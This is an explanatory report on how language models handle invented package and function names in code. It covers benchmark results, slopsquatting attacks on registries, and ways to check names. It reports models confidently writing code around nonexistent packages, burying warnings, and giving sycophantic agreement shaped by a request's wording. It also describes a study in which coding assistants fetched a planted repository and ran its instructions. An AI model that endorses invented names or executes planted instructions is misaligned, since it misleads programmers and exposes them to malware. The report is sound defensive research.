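The closest evidence on functions and recent models comes from Cipollone and colleagues. The strongest models they tested named most PyTorch functions correctly from a description. If judging whether a name exists is easier than producing it, those models would probably recognise at least as many real functions when asked about them by name. But it is unknown how often they would also say yes to an invented function, so a programmer can't tell how much to trust a "yes".

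Researchers could build such a test fairly easily from Cipollone and colleagues' records of what each library version contained, which left a name's existence unsettled in only 3.4% of cases. They could ask models about functions present in a given version, functions found only in other versions, and the invented names that models gave in the original experiment. If they also counted how often each real function appears in public code, they could see whether models confirm or deny that obscure functions exist.

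Anyone testing these answers would also have to decide what "exists" means. The class `torch.Size` has been in PyTorch since its earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. For earlier versions, the correct answer depends on whether the test checks the documentation or the software. Cipollone and colleagues count a name as present only if it is in both the documentation and the installed library, but a programmer about to run the code only needs it to be in the installed library.

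## Requests that assume an invented name is real

When a programmer asks for code that uses an invented name, most models write the code without flagging the name. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, 17 models with downloadable weights complied with about 72% of requests that contained a plausible invented name.

### How the benchmark plants a name

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no correct program can satisfy, each with a one-sentence memo explaining why. One request mentions `express-fastrouter`, which sounds like an add-on for the web framework Express, but according to the memo, nobody has published it on npm. Like `numpy.linalg.lu`, the name combines a real library with a plausible feature.

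About 106 of the requests contain plausible names for things that don't exist, including packages, standard-library functions, header files and compiler options. Another 118 ask for something theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. The rest include misspelled names of real packages and altered versions of textbook problems.

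The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, which a model that refused every request would fail. They made these by changing as little of a request as possible, for example by replacing the invented crate with a real one that does the same job.

As with `serde_ultra`, a response that points out the problem counts as a refusal, and one that uses the invented name counts as a hallucination even if it includes a warning. A response that corrects a misspelled name and uses the real package counts as correct.

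Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 6,137 responses, using the memos as a guide. One of the researchers also labelled 138 of them and agreed with the judge on 94%. That figure is a little high, because the researcher labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts but then reconsidered every disagreement. The judge's accuracy is a minor concern for planted names, since it's easy to see whether code imports `express-fastrouter`. It's harder to judge whether a model gave an adequate warning, and the researcher and the judge agreed on that for only 67% of the hallucinations.

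### Results for invented packages and functions

Across all 270 requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The table shows the hallucination rate by model size in billions of weights (B).

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | All plausible invented names | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 |
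| 80B and above (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 |

The larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but they still accepted most of the plausible names. Results also varied by ecosystem:

| Invented name | All models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package | 63% | 50% |
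| Java API | 33% | 15% |

These rates come from only 12 requests for npm and 10 for Rust, so the choice of names affects them. Still, the gap between npm and Java is large. One possible reason is that npm holds millions of packages, many of them tiny, so unfamiliar names are common there, while Java's core libraries are smaller and thoroughly documented. If so, models should also reject an invented function in a well-known module such as `numpy.linalg` more often than an invented package, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

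Models caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages. A misspelling resembles a name that occurs often in the training data, so the model has a real name to correct it to, which it doesn't have for an entirely invented name.

Dasu and colleagues calculate that the choice of request explains 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model 15%. For ten of the 12 npm requests, at least 16 of the 17 models accepted the invented name, so switching to a better model would seldom have helped with those requests.

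Models are far more likely to accept a fake name in a request than to invent one. The latest version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that only 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned by five 2026 models were invented. A low rate on such a test is therefore no reason to expect a model to notice when a programmer gets a name wrong.

### A convincing answer about a package that doesn't exist

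In one request, a programmer on a deadline wants to read settings from a file into environment variables with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a name that nobody has published on npm. Dasu and colleagues quote part of the response from DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study.

The response begins with the command `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`. It then gives a one-line example that loads the package and calls its `config` function, and a longer example with three options: `path` for the file's location, `encoding` for its text format and `debug` for extra messages. It also includes a TypeScript version and a warning not to commit the settings file to version control. It does not mention that the package might not exist. Given the same request, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real.

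Most of this is true of `dotenv`, a real and very popular package that loads environment variables through a `config` function with those same three options. The response reads like `dotenv`'s documentation with the name changed, which may be why it is so convincing. A programmer who noticed the problem could probably fix the code by installing `dotenv` instead.

Other invented details follow from general rules. When a request named the nonexistent crate `regex_jit`, DeepSeek-V3.2 pinned it to version 0.1.0, the number Rust's tools give every new crate. When another request named an invented Rust compiler option, `-Zsecure-runtime`, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B replied that the option was unstable and needed an experimental build of the compiler, as real `-Z` options do. It also gave installation commands and a troubleshooting table. A model can work out details like these from the name alone, so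 they are not evidence that the crate or option exists.

### Warnings that come with the code

Dasu and colleagues call the 19% of hallucinations that came with a warning "hedged compliance". Another 66% were confident and had no warning. In most of the rest, the model solved a different problem without saying so.

Warnings were rarer than 19% for invented names. The researchers also sorted the hallucinations by where the fault would show up. Combining the two classifications shows that only about 13% of the hallucinations that installed, imported or called something nonexistent came with a warning, while about 85% were confident. These figures are rough because the judge and the researcher often disagreed about warnings.

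The models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged most often. Dasu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model first learns to notice a suspect request and only later learns to act on it. That is plausible, but the evidence is a weak correlation across different models (−0.46, p = 0.06), and the study didn't follow any model through its training.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026), a study from outside programming, examined 240 responses from gpt-oss 20B and Qwen 3 32B that supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning text that the model generated before its final answer contained doubts. Where an assistant displays this text, it is worth checking for doubts that the answer leaves out.

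In a further 18% of the hallucinations on plausible names, the code used only real packages and functions, and the invented name appeared in a comment, a function name or the explanation. Such code can run without errors, so the programmer may conclude that the invented thing exists and that the program uses it.

### The effect of wording

Each request in the benchmark uses one of ten phrasings, which present the same kind of task in different social settings. The table gives the hallucination rates for six of these phrasings, across all request types.

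| Phrasing | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short example" | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to" | 63% |
| "My tech lead asked me to" | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to" | 52% |
| "Quick question, how do I" | 44% |
| "I'm learning [language] and want to" | 43% |

Dasu and colleagues suggest that the main factor is whether the request sounds like settled work or an open question. Pressure from a boss or a deadline doesn't seem to be the main cause, since those phrasings fall in the middle. The gap between the documentation phrasing and the two lowest phrasings is 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). The order stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the category of request, but each task had only one phrasing, so differences between tasks could still account for some of the gap.

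*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by giving models the same content in different forms. The researchers took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rewrote each one as a set of statements. Across GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) was 24 percentage points higher for the statements than for the questions, and it increased with the user's apparent certainty. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The experiment shows that wording by itself changes how models respond, but its questions had no right answers, so it can't show an effect on factual errors.

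Sathyanathan and colleagues tested about 13,000 factual claims from health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. The more firmly the user assumed a false claim, the more often models supported it. With reasoning turned on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. A request for code that uses `serde_ultra` is similar, because it also asks the model to produce something that depends on a false assumption.

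The closest comparison with package names is Jung and Gonen's *PhantomBench* (2026). They recombined parts of real terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text. They then asked models whether a term existed, or asked what it meant as if it were real. The table shows the percentage of responses that treated the invented term as real.

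| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 |

Dasu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss 20B, which accepted 79% of their plausible invented package names. If it treats packages as it treats scientific terms, it would reject many of those names if asked directly whether they exist. It would then help a programmer who doubts a name to ask whether it exists before asking for code. But asking directly doesn't always help. When Jung and Gonen used invented names of events and creative works instead of scientific terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated about 29% as real, whether the question asked if they existed or assumed that they did.

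Having a model generate many solutions and pick the best is a less promising remedy. *Verification Trap* (2026) found that false premises in programming tasks lowered the quality of first attempts, and that choosing the top-ranked of 64 candidates did not remove the effect. Models also wrote fewer tests that could expose a wrong solution when the task contained a false premise.

### Whether more suspicion would cost anything

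Only 1 of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so models could apparently be far stricter about names without refusing many valid requests. But the controls that name a package will usually name a well-known one, such as `serde`, so they provide little evidence of how often a stricter model would reject a real but obscure package.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented concepts, rare real ones and common real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, the rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare ones but only 0.32 with those for common ones. The models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones. A model that confirms fewer invented functions could therefore also wrongly deny that more little-used functions exist.

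### How much size helps

Acceptance of plausible invented names fell from 88% to 61% as model size increased, so Dasu and colleagues' conclusion that size doesn't teach models what doesn't exist goes too far if taken literally. The correlation between size and acceptance was −0.47, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). With only 17 models, this result is compatible with either a moderate benefit from size or none.

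One model, MiniMax-M3, accounts for most of the improvement from the middle group to the largest models. Without it, the largest models' average would be about 69% instead of 61%, close to the middle group's 71%. For npm packages and Rust crates, their average without it would be about 94%, slightly worse than the middle group's 90%.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so newer training methods may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also compressed the weights of the 12 models with up to 32B parameters to 4 bits each, but ran the larger models at full precision.

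Compression probably makes the smaller models look worse than they are. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models for commands to install Go packages, at full precision and after compression. On one set of tasks, 4-bit compression raised the smallest model's share of invented packages from 54% to 99%. Compression generally did less harm to larger models, and the 7B model's share fell from 34% to 10% on one set. If compression had a similar effect in Dasu and colleagues' study, the benefit of a larger model is smaller than their figures suggest.

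Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences, but the results conflict. The researchers emphasise gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which accepted plausible names almost equally often (79% and 80%). These two models differ less than their names suggest, since they use 3.6 and 5.1 billion weights for each token. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B are an equally good comparison, since both date from 2024 and both were compressed. Their overall hallucination rates were 69% and 37%, but these rates include the theoretical impossibilities, so the larger model's improvement on invented names may be smaller.

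Larger models invent fewer package names, but they are not always better at rejecting an invented name in a request. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found reductions of 16 to 21 percentage points in invented names within each model family. For DeepSeek's models, going from 1.3B to 6.7B cut the invented share of package names from 36% to 13% in Python, but only from 49% to 45% in Rust. Rejecting an invented name is harder than not inventing one, because the model needs some sense of what is missing from the registry rather than just knowledge of a real package that does the job. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the largest model in a family was sometimes worse than a smaller one. For example, Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms as if they were real, compared with 26% for the 8B version.

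### The exception and its unanswered prompts

MiniMax-M3 accepted only 31% of the plausible invented names overall, but it accepted half of the invented npm packages and Rust crates. Even if it accepted every real package of these two kinds, its acceptance would only double the odds that a package is real.

On 28 of the 361 prompts, it also reasoned until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens and never answered. With a limit eight times as high, it finished 23 of those but still failed on the other five. Unanswered prompts don't explain its success with invented names, because 17 of the 28 were theoretical impossibilities and 8 were solvable controls. The researchers also counted them as failures, which made its score worse.

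In the study by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 ran out of tokens on 20 of the 270 impossible requests (7%) and on 8 of the 91 solvable ones (9%). These results give little support to their suggestion to treat running out of tokens as a sign that a task may be impossible. It seems to indicate a difficult subject, whether or not the task has a solution.

Long reasoning may have helped MiniMax-M3, but reasoning alone isn't enough to prevent hallucination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B also reasons before it answers, yet it hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason. Something else in MiniMax-M3's training may matter as much.

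### Closed models from 2026

The available tests of closed models use many kinds of false premises. One of them, BullshitBench v2, has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense, according to Arena, a company that compares AI models. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, 40 of the questions concern software, and one technique is to mention a plausible framework that doesn't exist.

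Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each clearly rejected 48%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had accepted every invented npm package and Rust crate in Dasu and colleagues' study, rejected 13%. Larger models tended to do better, but size did not fully explain the differences between developers, and more reasoning often made models worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to challenge a bad premise. If so, a closed model could do much better on planted names than the open models in Dasu and colleagues' study.

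Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have helped its score. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a personal blog post, argues that the test measures willingness to refuse more than ability to detect nonsense. About 6% of the answers that the judges marked as accepting the premise explicitly identified it as made up. These answers are another case of hedged compliance, and the difference between refusing and detecting may not matter to a programmer who gets unusable code along with the warning.

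Anthropic also tests its own models on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty rates of 80% for that model, 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither Anthropic's figures nor Arena's include a separate rate for invented packages or functions.

Dasu and colleagues tested models without tools, but many assistants can now search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped commercial assistants reject invented terms, probably because the search found nothing. Search is less dependable for code in general. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counted invented packages, functions and parameters in answers to programming questions. Web search cut the rate from 32% to 16% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly higher rate with search (29%)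 than without it (26%). Those questions contained no planted names, so the models had to find libraries that could do a job. That is harder to settle with one search than whether a particular package exists.

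## What a wrong confirmation can cost

Most invented names waste only a few minutes of a programmer's time, because the program stops with an error. An invented call can do more harm if it goes to another company's server or sits in code that rarely runs, since the error may appear only after customers are using the program. Invented packages carry the greatest risk, because an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it. This has happened, but people have so far registered only about 1% of the names that models invent.

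### Errors that appear at once

When a program calls a nonexistent function in an installed library, the error message usually identifies the problem. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code hallucinations, includes an example that uses SQLAlchemy, a Python library for databases. The faulty line passes `nullable=False` to the function `sa.column`, and the error message identifies `nullable` as an unexpected argument to `column()`. `sa.Column` accepts that argument, so the fix is to capitalize the "c".

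Another mistake from the benchmark takes a little longer to fix. The line `from Pillow import Image` fails with an error saying there is no module named `Pillow`. Running `pip install Pillow` installs the right package, but the error remains because programs import that package as `PIL`.

Dasu and colleagues claim the opposite, that hallucinations are hard to catch because they often compile and run. They disagree with Willison partly because they define hallucinations differently. Willison means references to things that don't exist, while Dasu and colleagues also include code presented as doing something impossible, which can run and return a wrong answer. The programming language also matters, because Java and Rust compilers check that each function exists before the program starts, while Python looks a function up only when it reaches the call.

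### Errors that appear late

A Python program can therefore contain a call to `numpy.linalg.lu` for months without failing, if the call is in a branch that handles an unusual kind of input. Willison writes that he has regretted almost every time he assumed some code worked without running it, and one of his examples is a condition that rarely occurs.

A program can also hide the error. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes a tendency of AI coding tools to write programs that carry on quietly after something fails. Suppose a model puts these lines inside a function:

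```python
try:
    P, L, U = numpy.linalg.lu(A)
except Exception:
    return None
```

The call always fails, because NumPy has no such function, but the last two lines catch the error and return an empty result. The rest of the program may treat that result as "this matrix has no LU decomposition". The code then runs without an error message, so the programmer has to notice that the answer is wrong.

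Type checkers, which examine code without running it, can find some invented calls in branches that nobody has tested. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks.

An invented web address causes a different problem, because only the company that runs the service can say whether the address is valid. All the functions in the program may exist, so it compiles without errors. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* found that open models invented parameters as well as addresses, with as many as 31% of the parameter names invalid. If a service ignores parameters it doesn't recognise, the request succeeds but leaves out something the programmer wanted, such as a calendar's time zone.

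Running the code to check it can also do damage. Of the 395 endpoints in that benchmark, 222 use a request type other than GET, and many of these create, change or delete something. The researchers intercepted every request because code written by a model could otherwise have sent anything to an outside server. Programmers often substitute a fake service for the real one in their own tests too. If the fake service accepts any address, code that uses an invented one will pass every test and fail when it first contacts the real service.

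### Packages that anyone can register

Only NumPy's developers can add a function called `lu` to `numpy.linalg`, but anyone with an email address can register an unused package name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. The command to install a package that a model invented may give a harmless error until an attacker registers the name, after which the same command installs the attacker's code.

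The attacker's code may run before the programmer runs any of their own. Spracklen and colleagues note that installing a Python or JavaScript package can itself execute code. That code has the same access to files and passwords as the person who ran the install command.

Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack depends on how often models invent package names, whether those names are predictable, and whether attackers register them.

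### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues produced the standard measurements in a paper presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models of 2023 and 2024. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%.

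Only a small part of this comes from install commands that models wrote without prompting, which appeared in about 7% of the output. The researchers got the other names by asking each model, twice per sample, which packages the code or the task required. The percentages therefore describe how models answer when asked for package names, as a programmer might ask after a "module not found" error.

For the 2026 replication, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov collected 199,840 answers from five newer models. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import statements in each answer, then checked them against the live registries in November. The table shows the results as percentages.

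| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of affected answers. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

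These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10% and counted 127 names that all five models invented. Press articles repeated those numbers, including *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from October. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The largest cause was that Churilov had counted correct import statements as errors when a package's import name differed from its install name, as with `PIL` and Pillow.

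The best of the 2026 models is almost level with GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected names differently, and it includes no model released after March 2026.

DeepSeek V3.2 has closed the gap between open and commercial models, but it is far larger than the open models in the earlier study. Small models that people run on their own computers can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that all eight models it tested invented packages, and that the smallest DeepSeek model invented 39% of the packages it named across four languages.

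The studies disagree about whether Python or JavaScript is safer. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), but all five of Churilov's models did worse in Python, and *Importing Phantoms* also found JavaScript safer. Rust looks riskier than either, with an average of 24.74% in that study. It was also among the hardest languages in the 2026 study of small models. *Importing Phantoms* suggests that models have seen less Rust code.

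### Names that come back

An attacker can use an invented name only if a model later gives it to someone else. In Spracklen and colleagues' reruns, 58% of invented names came back more than once, including 43% that came back all ten times.

Making a model's output less random doesn't solve the problem. A model's temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next token. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more packages at high temperatures, with a rate of up to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. But the rate also rose slightly when they restricted the models to the most likely tokens, so many of the invented names are evidently the model's first choice.

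Most names in that study came from only one model each, so an attacker would have to choose a model to target. Churilov found 104 names that all five of the newer models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker could therefore reach many of the people who receive an invented name without registering thousands of packages.

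Registries already block some of the names. Four of the 16 npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so an outsider can't publish under them. PyPI also prohibits certain names, but there is no current count of how many of the 88 remain available.

### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov could measure this because he accidentally published the list of shared names in a public code repository. The list went up on April 30, 2026, one day after he had sent it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, and stayed up until November 7. He could then compare the published names with invented names that nobody had published.

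| Group | Invented names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Unpublished | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |

Publishing the names had no detectable effect on whether they were registered. Churilov's main comparison used only names of similar length and frequency, and found 0 registrations among 87 published names and 2 among 101 unpublished ones. The test was small, so it could have reliably detected a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, but not a doubling. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a list of names became widely known.

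Some of the 25 registrations may have been harmless, because researchers also reserve names to keep attackers from using them. The published name led to an empty package, and one of the unpublished names was openly declared as a reservation. npm removed one package that contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the danger. On average, about 2.7% of answers contained an invented package. If only the one known package was malicious, and models suggest every invented name equally often, the share of answers that name a malicious package is

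$$0.027 \times \frac{1}{2282} \approx 0.000012$$

That is about 12 answers in a million. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the figure would be about 270 in a million. A malicious package causes harm only if someone installs it before the registry removes it.

The estimate leaves out any attacker who acted before April 2026, because Churilov counted a name as real if its package already existed when the model produced it. A successful attack from 2025 would therefore make a model look more accurate. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

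There is some evidence of earlier attacks. Churilov's models suggested at least 23 other names whose packages the registries had already removed as malware. Thirteen were on npm, which now holds the names so that nobody else can use them, and ten were on PyPI. The models recommended these names even after the removals, so a familiar-sounding name is not necessarily safe.

Some of the 23 names labelled as malware may have belonged to researchers hunting for rewards rather than to criminals. Churilov relied on OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, such researchers accounted for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV from October 2024 to January 2025.

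### One invented name in 237 projects

The best-documented case of 2026 began with a skill, a file that tells an AI agent how to do a particular job. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by the security researcher Eriksen, describes how an invented package, `react-codeshift`, spread through these files.

The name `react-codeshift` combines the names of two real tools for updating JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced it to October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to a public project, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. `npx` runs a package, downloading it first if necessary. It asks for confirmation before installing anything new, but Eriksen writes that agents approve the request, as most people would.

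Other people copied the project. About a hundred copies kept the file in its original place, one user added the file to more than 30 of their own projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 14, 2026, 237 projects on GitHub mentioned the package name. Eriksen registered the name on npm that day to keep it from attackers. His package is an empty placeholder, and nobody was harmed.

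Most of the projects were copies of one source and none was a major project, so their number makes the case sound larger than it was. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to automatic copying and security scans, and then between one and four a day. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That seems likely, because downloads of other placeholders usually fall to zero, but download counts don't identify who or what made each request. 張 reports that 237 projects downloaded the package automatically, but Eriksen did not find that.

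In an older experiment, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had invented. People downloaded it, and other projects came to depend on it. Spracklen and colleagues cite this as proof that the attack is practical. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, says Alibaba was lucky that Lanyado found the name before an attacker did.

OpenSourceMalware describes a package with a model-invented name that was still on npm, with 168,000 downloads, after people had reported it. That number isn't a count of victims, because many downloads come from machines that copy or scan every new package, as Eriksen's first-day figures illustrate.

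### Agents that install without asking

A person who sees an unfamiliar package name has a chance to look it up, but an agent may choose the name, fetch the code and run it within seconds. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied this problem with GitHub repositories, whose addresses combine an owner's name and a project's name. Programmers often remember only the project's name, so they ask an assistant to fetch the project and leave the model to fill in the owner's name.

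Without web access, six models from 2025 gave the wrong owner for 92.4% of requests about ten popular projects created that year. For five famous projects from before 2019, the error rate was 0.9%. Most of the wrong addresses would only have caused an error or fetched an unrelated project. But in 27% of the answers about recent projects, the models gave an owner's name that nobody had registered, so an attacker could have claimed it.

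In one set of tests with the coding assistant Cursor, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the assistant searched the web first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. It skipped the search about a third of the time. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses for the recent projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched less often, was wrong 71.5% of the time.

Spira and colleagues then registered one of the false addresses and briefly placed test instructions there. Six coding assistants fetched the planted project in 35% to 100% of attempts. In 20% to 65% of all attempts, depending on the assistant and the test, they also carried out the planted instructions. The researchers used a single project that they knew models got wrong, and they warned the companies before publishing. The results show that an assistant can go from an invented name to running planted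 code without a human decision, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Skills have the same weakness as packages, because agents can download them from public registries by name. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to 12 models and agents. Depending on the model or agent, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names it recommended did not exist. The average for agents was 36.9%. These rates count each name once, however often it appears, so they can't be compared directly with Churilov's.

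Nearly all of these systems could search the web and were instructed to do so before recommending anything. Searching often didn't help, because the invented names were ordinary phrases for a capability or the names of well-known products. A search finds plenty of pages about text editors, for example, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name. When the researchers asked models to check the names, they accepted real and invented ones almost equally often and scored 51%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had done far better in the yes-or-no test of Python packages. Agent skills became a published standard only in December 2025, so most of the models could not have learned skill names in training.

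### Where running the code is enough

Willison's advice to run the code and see works for a function in a library that the programmer has already installed from a trustworthy source, as long as the test reaches the call and the program doesn't hide the failure. Wrongly confirming that `numpy.linalg.lu` exists, for example, does little harm.

For web services, the advice works if the programmer can send requests to a test account where they can't change anything important. Tests that never contact the service will not reveal that the model invented an address.

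For packages, the advice fails, because a successful installation shows only that somebody has registered the name.

The danger is still rare, and someone could reasonably ask whether it deserves much attention. An illustration with assumed costs suggests that it does. If one answer in ten contains an invented function and each one wastes a minute, the average loss is 6 seconds per answer. If cleaning up after a malicious package takes 1,000 hours of work, and 12 answers in a million lead to one, the average loss is

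$$1000 \text{ hours} \times 0.000012 = 0.012 \text{ hours} \approx 43 \text{ seconds}$$

per answer. That is for a programmer or agent that installs every package a model names. Most programmers don't, and many malicious packages would do less damage. But the example shows why counting errors is a poor way to judge their cost, and why it makes sense to check an unfamiliar package before installing it even though most invented names lead nowhere.

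## Checking the answer against documentation, registries and installed code

The copy of a library installed on a programmer's own machine is the best place to check whether they can call a function. Documentation is a better guide to what the function does, and a registry shows only whether someone has taken a package name. All of these checks can mislead, so it helps to know what a positive or negative result from each one shows.

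### Asking Python directly

Someone who wants to know whether `numpy.linalg.lu` exists can run these lines in the same environment as their project:

```python
import inspect
import numpy

print(numpy.__version__)
print(hasattr(numpy.linalg, "lu"))
print(hasattr(numpy.linalg, "qr"))
print(inspect.signature(numpy.linalg.qr))
```

If NumPy is missing, the second line stops with a "module not found" error. Otherwise Python prints the installed version, then `False` for `lu` and `True` for `qr`. The last line prints `(a, mode='reduced')`, which lists the parameters of `qr` and the default value of `mode`.

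Python can also test a particular call without running the function. `inspect.signature(numpy.linalg.qr).bind(None, pivoting=True)` raises a `TypeError` because `qr` has no parameter called `pivoting`. `None` can stand in for the matrix because the test checks only the number and names of the arguments. Jain and colleagues used the same idea to grade the calls in CloudAPIBench.

`hasattr` can return `False` for a submodule that is installed but not yet loaded. In a new Python session, `import xml` followed by `hasattr(xml, "etree")` gives `False` because `import xml` doesn't load `xml.etree`, although that submodule comes with Python. After `import xml.etree`, the same test gives `True`. The programmer should therefore import the module that is supposed to contain the function before testing for it. The result also applies only to the installed version of the library. The current NumPy release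 correctly gives `False` for `numpy.top_k`, although the development version already has the function.

Some attributes appear only while a program runs. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a linear regression object has no `coef_` attribute until the program fits it to data. The AWS library for Python creates the methods for each service when the program connects to that service, so the programmer has to test the resulting object rather than the library. Those methods have the signature `(*args, **kwargs)`, which accepts any argument name, so an invented parameter passes the `bind` test and fails only when the program calls the method.

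`hasattr` can also return `True` for a name that the library doesn't define. If a pandas table has a column called `price`, the table also has an attribute with that name. Programmers often use `Mock` objects in tests as substitutes for real ones, and `hasattr` returns `True` for almost any name on a `Mock`.

Importing a package runs its code, so this check is safe only for packages that the programmer already trusts.

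### Checking every call in a program

A program can contain dozens of calls, which are tedious to test one at a time. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates the check for Python. The tool collects the imports and function calls in a program without running it. It then imports each library, records its version, lists its functions and looks for calls that aren't on the list. If a program calls `pd.read_exel`, which doesn't exist in pandas, the tool suggests the closest spelling, `pd.read_excel`.

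The researchers tested the tool on 200 short programs that use five common libraries. It caught 141 of the 161 programs with mistakes and raised no false alarms on the 39 without any. With so few clean programs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. The tool repaired 124 of the faulty programs, and analysing all 200 took less than 0.2 seconds.

Nearly all the mistakes were misspellings or missing imports, which are easier to repair than a plausible invented name. The tool could use its list to detect that `numpy.linalg.lu` is missing, but replacing it with the closest spelling in that module would give `qr`, a different factorization. Khati and colleagues saw the same problem when their tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that needed `np.mean`.

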